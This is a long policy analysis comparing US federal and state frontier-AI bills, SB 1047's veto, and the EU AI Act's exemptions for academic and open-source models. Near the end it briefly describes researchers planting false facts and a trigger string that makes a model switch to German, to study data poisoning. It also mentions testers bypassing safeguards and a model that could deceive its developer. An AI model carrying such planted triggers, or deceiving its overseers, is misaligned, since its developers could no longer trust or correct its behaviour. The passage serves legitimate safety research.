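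Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. That comparison does not settle which proposal has the wider scope, because a 10^25 threshold would include smaller, more efficient models from large companies, which the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold leaves out.

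### Developer B under "and" and "or"

Developer B has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and spent $2 billion on research in a year, but has no revenue. It exceeds the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and the spending threshold for a large developer. But a large developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue, so B stays in the lowest tier. It would have to describe its model and report incidents, but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Under Anthropic's framework, B's research spending alone would make it subject to every duty, including testing for catastrophic risks and outside evaluation.

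King criticises the same gap in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, where a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never need a licensed verifier. He recommends treating a developer as very large if it exceeds either the revenue or the spending threshold. His amendment would cover a laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years without revenue, but not B, whose $2 billion is below the top tier's threshold.

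To move B into the middle tier, Congress would also have to change the definition of a large developer. If it replaced "and" with "or" there, the low revenue threshold of $50 million over three years would bring in small companies. A small frontier developer with $20 million a year in sales would need a framework and an audit however little it spent. Congress could cover B without that effect by dropping the revenue condition from the middle tier and keeping the $1 billion spending threshold.

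If B began to sell its model, the FRONTIER Act would cover B much sooner than the state laws would. In the earlier example, B earns $600 million between March and December 2027, or $60 million a month. If the bill were already law and its initial deadlines had passed, B would become a large developer on 1 April 2027, because the bill applies the test on the first day of each month. It would then need a safety framework by the end of June. Under the state laws, B would not become a large developer until January 2028. The revenue condition would keep B out of that category for longer if B gave its model away or used it only internally.

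Anthropic's single tier also has a weakness. If B had trained the same model on a research budget of $700 million, it would have been below both financial thresholds and had no duties, not even to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would still impose its basic duties, because its lowest tier has no financial test. A law could combine the two approaches by imposing basic duties on every developer above a compute threshold and heavier ones on developers that exceed either financial threshold.

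Developers A, C, D and E are easier to classify. If A sustained its $20 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI research spending for three years, it would be a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's framework would cover it too. C, D and E trained their models with less than 10^25 FLOP, so neither proposal would impose duties on them.

### Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold

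David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected to the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft the day after Politico's report. He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

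Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. Grok-3 used about 46 times as much in February 2025, and Kumar and Manning expect more than 100 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for a run of that size, which many start-ups could pay. If the law had no other test, his prediction about start-ups would be plausible. "Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because most technology companies do not train large models.

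The framework's financial test resolves much of this objection. A start-up that spends $30 million a year on AI is at 3% of the $1 billion spending threshold. If its spending doubled every year, it would take about five years to reach the threshold, and by then it could easily pay for a safety framework. Unless the draft bill omitted the financial test, the 10^25 threshold would mainly add models from companies that are already large.

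Sacks's concern about the future still partly applies. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation but specifies no such adjustment for the $1 billion spending threshold. Because AI budgets are growing quickly, more companies will exceed that threshold unless the annual review raises it.

A year earlier, after Anthropic supported California's SB 53, Sacks had accused the company more broadly of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and said state regulation was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

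In August 2026 Sacks criticised another regulatory proposal as a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected that companies would have to wait for tests before releasing their models, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Anthropic's framework does not require government approval before each release, but one of its options would let an agency stop further releases by a developer that had broken the rules.

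Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on what he considered the four main points of criticism: the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic and the lack of changes after the summer's incidents. The blogger thezvi quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The compute threshold is not one of the four. Most of these criticisms were that the draft was too weak, whereas Sacks thought it covered too much.

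### State laws and the burden on small developers

Both bills would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. Industry groups argue that this would help small firms in particular. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said conflicting state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from certain states. If a lawyer charges $20,000 to review each state's rules, a company of any size pays $400,000 to cover 20 states, which is a heavier burden for a small one.

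But the argument gives little support to overriding state laws on frontier models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois impose no frontier duties on a start-up that has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so replacing them would save it almost nothing. One of Schruers's examples was online age verification, and the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep laws that protect minors. Small firms would save much only if the bill preempted other kinds of state law, and it mostly leaves those in place.

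The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A small company's compliance costs depend only on the enacted laws that apply to its business. Mint's opinion article *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* argues that unstable federal policy also burdens small businesses most, because they lack large compliance teams.

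The FRONTIER Act would help small developers in a different way, by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers of any size concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Illinois, for example, could not require E to report that its distilled model had broken into another company's database, and the federal bill would not require it either. The ban would spare small developers some paperwork, but it would also stop states from addressing dangerous models below the federal threshold.

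### After the November 2026 elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

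Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. She had not released the full text by 29 November, but according to a summary she released on 19 November, the new version would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Small developers could lose some of the protection that the July text gives them, because a state law covering models below 10^26 operations might count as more protective. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. They do not mention any change to the revenue condition that keeps B in the lowest tier.

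Anthropic's proposal is still a draft, and Cimino said the company would revise its language on state laws. Senate Republican leader John Thune has drafted a separate catastrophic-risk bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Democrats will need some Republican support for any of these proposals, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

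## California's SB 1047 and the fear of harm to universities and open models

In 2024 many university researchers opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have regulated almost none of their own work. They feared it would stop companies from publishing the open-weight models that academic research depends on. The legislature passed the bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener, in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

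### What the bill would have required

The final text, Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning counted as the new model's developer.

These thresholds were far above what universities could afford. Even if Developer D, the university consortium, had used all of its 6×10^24 operations to fine-tune a covered model, it would have reached only a fifth of the fine-tuning threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds, but the cost conditions would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. So the agency could not have extended the bill to a $20 million university training run, however low it set the compute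 threshold. The bill also applied only to "persons", and its definition of that term seems to leave out government bodies. That might have exempted the University of California altogether, though not a private university such as Stanford.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol that included tests, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours.

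Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

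Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In early August, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, described a version that included criminal penalties, created a Frontier Model Division, and required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The final text has only civil remedies and requires developers to take reasonable care. It replaces the division with a nine-member board, with one seat reserved for the open-source community and two for academics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), amendments also limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

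### How a law for large companies could affect universities

The researchers' argument begins with the cost of training. In *'The Godmother of AI'* (2024), a Fortune article, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold, though she thought more public investment could take them above it. Universities depend instead on models that companies have trained and published. Mozilla (2024) told Wiener that open models give academic institutions access to AI and make it easier for researchers to test a model's capabilities and risks.

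Some kinds of research are hard to do with a closed model. A researcher who sends questions to a company's server sees only the answers, and the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. With the weights, she can examine the calculations that produced an answer, retrain the model and keep an identical copy for later work. In a coalition letter against an earlier draft of the bill, the R Street Institute said open models had been essential to research on safety and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

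The companies publishing the strongest open models might soon cross the threshold. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 38% of the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered a successor trained with three times as much compute if the training cost more than $100 million.

If the law held a company responsible for downloaded copies of its model that it could no longer control, the company's safest choice would be to keep the weights private. Universities would then lose access to new frontier models, even though the law placed no duties on them. Li called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI.

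Researchers from seven University of California campuses, joined by postdocs and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement with similar concerns. CalChamber quotes the signers as also objecting to the "unscientific nature" of AI risk forecasting and to "near-term carve outs" for open models that they considered insufficient. Joseph Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, said in a comment added to *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues) that open models were essential even for work on AI safety. Most of that letter's 228 signatories worked in industry.

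Academics were divided. Berkeley's Stuart Russell, Bin Yu and Hany Farid signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024), as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Some people in the debate also had business interests or political ties. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Wiener's office helped place an article by Bengio in the magazine.

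### The shutdown duty

Li warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. The bill's final text does not support this fear, since it defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any copies or derivatives that the developer controlled. So a university running a downloaded copy on its own computers could have kept using it.

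Bengio made this point nine days after Li's article, in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He said the exception was there so that open-source developers could comply. Supporters had described the duty this way since May, so Li's reading was already disputed when she wrote.

The bill would also have required cloud companies to be able to shut down the computing resources of customers who used enough to train a covered model. That could have interrupted a very large university project, but not a laboratory that rented a few dozen chips to study an existing model.

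### Responsibility for other people's changes

Li also objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse, although no developer can predict every use. Russell and colleagues replied that a developer would owe damages only if four conditions were met:

- The model caused or materially enabled a catastrophic harm.
- It was above the compute and cost thresholds.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have taken its place.
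- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

On this account, a developer would not have been liable under the bill for an ordinary scam, or for a disaster that it had taken reasonable care to prevent. Negligence law already requires such care, as Russell and colleagues noted, so part of the liability was not new. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), supporters added that the bill required no licence and did not impose strict liability, which applies even without fault. The four conditions concern damages after a catastrophe, but the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

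The critics had a stronger case on modified models. A developer had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives of its model from causing critical harm, and could not release the model if those derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

Suppose a model can design a dangerous pathogen but refuses to. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor requests, repair weak safeguards and close suspicious accounts. If it publishes the weights, it knows that someone can retrain the model to stop refusing. SB 1047 might therefore have allowed the company to sell access to the model but not to publish its weights.

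The bill's definition of a derivative makes the extent of this duty uncertain. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes almost anything a university or a criminal would do. This may have been a drafting mistake. The exclusion would not have reassured a careful company, because the safety protocol had to address modifications regardless of cost.

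Supporters accepted that the bill might deter some open releases. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would be more than a "trivial box-checking exercise". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material, and that its developer could no longer recall. Russell and colleagues thought a company *should* keep weights private if publishing them posed a real and unreasonable risk. The two sides disagreed less about what this part of the bill meant than about whether its effect would be desirable.

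### Whether companies would have stopped publishing weights

Russell and colleagues argued that liability would change a company's decision to release a model only if the company itself believed the risk was too high. This leaves out the benefits of open models to people outside the company. Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth $20 million to the company and $300 million to universities and other users, and the expected cost of misuse is $50 million. Society would gain $270 million from publication. But a company that had to pay for the misuse, and could not charge for the benefits to others, would lose $30 million.

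The bill's standard of reasonable care would have reduced this problem, because a careful company would not have had to pay. But a company could not have been sure that a court would consider it careful. The bill listed factors for judging care, including the quality of the company's safety protocol and how faithfully the company had followed it. The list was not exhaustive, but it omitted the value of open weights to research. A company that earned little from publishing weights might have decided that the legal risk was not worth taking.

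Because of the veto, nobody could test predictions about how many companies would have done so. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters (2024), but companies have reason to exaggerate the effects of laws they oppose.

The claim that academic AI would end was much less plausible than the claim that some releases would stop. According to Russell and colleagues, no model in 2024 met the bill's thresholds, so universities would have kept every open model they already had. Companies could also have kept publishing models below the thresholds, and those would have improved as training became more efficient. In its letter, the R Street Institute more carefully predicted that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. That would still have harmed research on abilities that appear only in the largest models.

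The value of preventing those releases depends on how dangerous the models are. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that strict rules would make sense if large models posed existential risks, but would otherwise be excessive. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. That recommendation was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The AI Security Institute later found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, which strengthens the supporters' case but does not make open weights any less useful to researchers.

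### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not adopt the researchers' argument, and mentioned neither open-weight models nor harm to university research.

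If small models are as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover the dangerous small models too, for instance with a capability threshold, not to leave the large ones unregulated. Newsom's message gives no example of a dangerous small model, so it is little help in deciding which small models a new law should cover.

The complaint about basic functions would lead to a law that regulates sensitive uses instead. But SB 1047 did not require a new safety test for each basic request. Its main duties applied to the model, because the developer could not know which customer would try to build a weapon. thezvi, who supported the bill, objected to regulating uses because the state has no way to enforce such restrictions against users or the systems themselves.

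A law that met both of Newsom's objections would cover dangerous specialised models of any size as well as high-risk uses of large ones. It might apply to a university laboratory that trained a small biology model, whereas SB 1047 would not have. The academics who opposed the bill wanted the veto, but Newsom's reasons for it could justify regulating more of their work. A year later he signed SB 53, which doesn't regulate small specialised models either.

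### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li for advice on future legislation, according to Fortune. Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 enacts the recommendations of the governor's working group. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use. SB 1047 would have placed the cluster within the University of California if possible, but only if the legislature funded the planning.

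SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the responsibility for other people's modifications. It also requires no audits and sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning. If a large company's own safety framework permits it to publish a frontier model's weights, SB 53 gives the state no power to prevent the release, even if others could easily remove the model's safeguards.

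It is unclear how much of this change was due to the academics. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047. These companies had far more to gain than the academics from weaker duties on frontier developers.

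## Exemptions for academic research and open models

The academics who opposed SB 1047 worried mainly about losing access to companies' models. A frontier law could also apply to universities if they trained models above its thresholds. Most academics have far too little computing power for that, but a few public projects train models that count as general-purpose under EU rules, and one is approaching the EU threshold for systemic risk.

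### How much computing power academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, found that the typical researcher could use four GPUs (the chips used to train most models) for days at a time. Most respondents used GPUs to fine-tune models, run them and train small ones. Only 17% pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so they may not be typical of the field.

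Four Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% utilisation perform about 9.6×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, they would take two years to reach 10^23 FLOP, 200 years to reach 10^25 and 2,000 years to reach 10^26. Many academics have slower chips. Four RTX 3090s, a desktop model popular among the respondents, would take about 28 years to reach even 10^23 FLOP.

Access to computing power is also very uneven. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the 229 researchers who answered the question had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to about 86% of the GPUs reported. The survey included people at companies, so it may overstate the differences among universities. Some academics get more computing power through internships and joint projects with companies, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*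 (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop.

A few universities and non-profit groups train much larger models on supercomputers or big clusters. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, lead a project called Apertus, which publishes its models' weights, training data and code. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) estimates that pre-training the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, took 6.74×10^24 FLOP. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes its successor, made by training the model on about two trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. By the usual formula, that added 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

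The table also includes OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Marin, from a project based at Stanford University. Both are open models from 2025 with 32 billion parameters, trained on roughly six trillion tokens.

| Computation | FLOP | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 chips for a week | 9.6×10^20 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
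| OLMo 3 32B or Marin 32B | About 1.2×10^24 | 12 times | 12% | 1.2% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 6.7×10^24 | 67 times | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | About 7.6×10^24 | 76 times | 76% | 7.6% |

The next Apertus model may cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reported in October 2026 that the project was already training the model on thousands of GPUs and planned to release it in 2027. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said it would be the largest model the project's own infrastructure could train. The first version used up to 4,096 GPUs. If the new one used the same number, each as fast as an H100 and at 40% utilisation, training would pass the threshold after about 71 days and reach 10^26 FLOP after almost two years.

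For academic developers, the EU's rules therefore matter now, while the American thresholds remain a long way off.

### What the EU exempts as research

The AI Act has no general exemption for universities. It exempts certain purposes and stages of work, whoever carries them out.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Suppose a university consortium trained a language model only to study how models memorise text, and shared it only with researchers doing similar studies. The Act would not apply, even if the training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the consortium then let a hospital use the model to summarise patient records, it would lose the exemption because research would no longer be the model's sole purpose. Other laws, such as those on copyright and data protection, would apply in both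 cases.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done for any purpose before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Companies can therefore rely on it as well as universities. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Recital 109, part of the Act's preamble, seems more generous than Article 2(6). It says that people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models, though it encourages them to. It does not require research to be the *sole* purpose, as Article 2(6) does. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law's articles, and cannot by itself create an exemption the articles do not contain.

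For academics, the most important question is often whether publishing a model's weights ends the research exemption. The European Commission's guidelines count the first upload of a model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing it on the market. A university could argue that the Act's definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, and that academic publication is not commercial. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so this argument might succeed for a model that interests only specialists, but it would be much weaker for one the university promotes to businesses.

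The Commission disregarded research models from universities and non-profits when it set the 10^23 threshold, but this does not exempt academic models above it.

### The exception for open-source models

Article 53(2) reduces the duties of providers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

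To qualify for the open-model exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission would reject a licence that required large users to buy separate permission, or that was free for academics but not for businesses. The developer can still sell optional support.

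A licence that permits only research or non-commercial use also disqualifies a model from the open-source exception. If D, out of caution, published its model for research use only, it would have to rely on the less certain argument that the model is exempt as research. Allowing everyone to use the model for any purpose would make it easier for D to qualify for the exception but harder to claim that research was the sole purpose.

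The Commission allows some restrictions for safety. A developer can verify users' identities, as long as the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

### How the EU rules apply to Apertus

Universities lead the Apertus project and use its models for research, but they also publish the models for general use. Xu and colleagues say Apertus should be a foundation for developers' products and services. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded it more than four million times by September 2026. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* reports that the canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version for translation. Research is therefore not the sole purpose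 of Apertus, so Article 2(6) would not exempt it. Article 2(8) exempted the development work only until release.

Apertus 1.5's training compute is between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so it would normally count as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The open-source exception would then exempt the project from providing technical documentation and from appointing an EU representative, which it would otherwise need because Switzerland is outside the EU.

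Whether Apertus qualifies for the exception depends partly on its download conditions. The weights have a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models. The project also uses this step to send updates to organisations that deploy the models. The European Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. Collecting contact details to warn users about a security flaw would probably be acceptable, but using them to announce new features would be harder to defend.

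The project must meet the copyright and data-summary duties in any case. Hernández-Cano and colleagues excluded web pages whose owners had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and also removed those owners' pages from copies collected in earlier years. This reduced one English dataset from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, or by about 8%, and a multilingual one by about 4%. The project also published documentation based on the EU's template. It released the first version of its model in September 2025, a month too late to get the two extra years that the Act gives older models to comply.

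If Apertus 2.0 is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the open-source exception will no longer apply. Its developers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties and provide the documentation they can now omit. They could reasonably contest the classification by arguing that the model is well behind the frontier, but they would have to comply while the Commission decided.

### New York's exemption and California's lack of one

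New York's RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are engaged in academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, *§ 1426. Exceptions*, 2026). This exemption remained in place after the 2026 amendments.

The wording covers Columbia University but apparently not Stanford or ETH Zurich, even if they do the same research. It also leaves out non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies, so the state's public universities might be outside the law anyway.

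A separate clause exempts Empire AI, a research consortium whose founders include Columbia, Cornell and the state's two public university systems. The state is investing $275 million in the consortium's computing centre, according to Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium*. The exemption covers the consortium and its institute at Buffalo, whether or not their work is academic research, but does not extend to everything the member institutions do.

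California's SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The legislature may have thought one unnecessary. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill as a light-touch measure for developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", and no academic model in the table reaches 8% of the threshold.

SB 53's lack of an exemption could matter if a university reached 10^26 operations. The law counts a developer's gross revenue from any source, and large private universities receive far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Such a university would probably be a *large* frontier developer and would have to write a safety framework. Developer B, with no revenue, would have only the basic duties. A New York university doing the same work as academic research would have no duties.

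### Where the exemptions stop

Suppose some of consortium D's researchers start a company to sell access to its 6×10^24 FLOP model. In the EU, research would no longer be the model's sole purpose. If D was the first to supply the model to the company there, the European Commission would normally treat D as the provider. Because the company charges for access, it could not use the open-source exception for any new model of its own. If it only fine-tuned D's model, using less than a third of the original compute, it would have no duties as a model provider.

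New York's rules could leave a larger gap. If a university in the state trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and transferred it to a spin-off, the spin-off would not be a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. The university could claim it trained the model as academic research. Neither would then have to publish a transparency report or report incidents. The attorney general could reply that training a model for sale is not academic research, but the statute does not define the term.

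The original RAISE Act had a clause on developers that transferred full intellectual property rights in a model. Mondaq interpreted the law to mean that universities lost their exemption if they transferred these rights to commercial entities. The amended law omits the clause, which makes it easier to avoid the law through such a transfer.

A company could not avoid New York's law by working with a university, because the exemption covers only the university. A developer that trained a model with Columbia, for example, would still have all its usual duties. The law's definition of a "person" also includes a group of people acting in concert, so the partnership might count as a developer too.

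It is less clear how much help makes a company a co-developer. Engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE gave technical support that was "instrumental" to Apertus, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Repairing a supercomputer differs from choosing the training data and objectives, but a company could do some of each. When a consortium develops a model, the EU usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. Naming a university as coordinator could therefore shift the duties from a rich company to a partner with few compliance staff.

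In the EU, publishing a model's weights for general use usually ends the research exemption. In New York, a university could argue that publication is part of academic research, since other scientists need the weights to check its results. This argument is persuasive for a small model that only specialists use. But if a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had a million users, the exemption would remove the duty to report incidents even though the model had the same reach as a commercial product.

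A state-backed training run of 10^26 operations is conceivable. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, it would cost about $70 million, roughly a quarter of New York's investment in Empire AI, though that investment also has to pay for the centre. The Empire AI consortium would owe no duties under the RAISE Act, even if it trained the model for businesses. In the EU, by contrast, a publicly funded model that was open to everyone would have the same systemic-risk duties as a commercial one.

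### Exempting institutions, activities or neither

An exemption for universities is easy to apply, because an institution knows whether it is accredited. Universities also have less commercial reason than companies to release a model before it is ready. But a stolen dangerous model can do the same harm whether a university or a company trained it. A broad exemption might also attract companies that want to avoid the law.

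Exempting research as an activity fits the risk better than exempting types of institution. A model that five people study on a secure computer can do much less harm than the same model on a public website. An activity-based exemption also treats a non-profit laboratory and a university alike. Its weakness is that purposes change and outsiders find them hard to check. A researcher can intend to study a model, then publish it and lose control over its use within a day.

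Universities also use AI outside research, such as in admissions, hiring and financial aid. UIDP, a group that connects universities with companies, said of the federal draft bill of June 2026 that clearer rules for training models might help higher education but would not be a blanket exemption, because state laws could still cover these uses. Exempting the whole institution would be hard to justify, since an applicant rejected by a biased system has the same complaint against a university as against an employer.

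Another option is to have no academic exemption and rely on a high threshold, which already spares nearly every university in the United States. The argument that compliance is too expensive is also weaker near the threshold, since a university that could pay for a $70 million training run could also pay to comply, or ask the government that funded the run to cover the cost.

A research exemption may suit some duties better than others. A university has little reason to publish a transparency report for a model that never leaves the laboratory, so an exemption could remove that duty. Reporting that a model was stolen or escaped the researchers' control takes little effort by comparison, and the information is just as useful when it comes from a university. The EU threshold needs a different solution because it already affects public projects well behind the frontier. Raising it, as Erben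 and colleagues recommend, would help Apertus without exempting a university that trained one of the world's most capable models.

### What outside researchers need

None of these exemptions helps an academic who wants to study someone else's frontier model. She cannot build one with four GPUs, so she depends on the access the developer gives her, which may be only paid queries.

Full access to Apertus lets researchers run experiments that they could not run by sending questions to a finished commercial model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted harmless false facts about Pokémon in its training data, with 50 documents for each falsehood. They also added conversations meant to teach the model to answer in German whenever it saw a certain string of characters. Researchers can now test whether such planted behaviour survives the later stages of training, which matters because an attacker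 could plant something worse. However, results from a model of this size may not hold for one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

A frontier law could require companies to give selected researchers deeper access. This access could range from a fixed copy of a model for repeat experiments to supervised work with its weights on the company's own computers. Supervised work would let academics study a model's internal calculations without creating another copy that could be stolen. The company would have to pay for staff and computing time, so legislators might limit the duty to the largest developers and let an independent body choose among the applicants.

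The RAISE Act does not create such a right, but it removes one obstacle. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore let a university test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. In May 2026 another New York State Senate bill proposed having third parties verify that large developers meet their legal duties. This is useful but would not let academics investigate their own questions.

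The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate models but gives academics no such right. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and may help develop a common approach. Until one exists, a company can dismiss an unwelcome finding by disputing the method.

Researchers also need legal protection. To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a tester may have to get around its safeguards, which developers' terms of use commonly forbid. The developer could close her account or sue her, even if she reported the flaw privately. The risk is greatest for academics who work without the developer's permission, and they are also the most able to publish results it dislikes.

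A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. For AI testing, it could require researchers to report dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing them, avoid other people's private data and stop testing once they have enough evidence. Criminals might pose as researchers, so the law could require testers to register with a university or public agency beforehand. Registration would also help the developer tell an approved test from a real attack and keep the tester's account open. Registration should not depend on the developer's consent, because companies could then refuse their critics.

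The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect employees but not outside testers. New York's amended law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the new state office, but it doesn't protect them from being sued over how they discovered it. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An academic who found that a model could deceive its developer might therefore risk a lawsuit to submit a report that the office didn't have to review.

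## Risks from models below the thresholds

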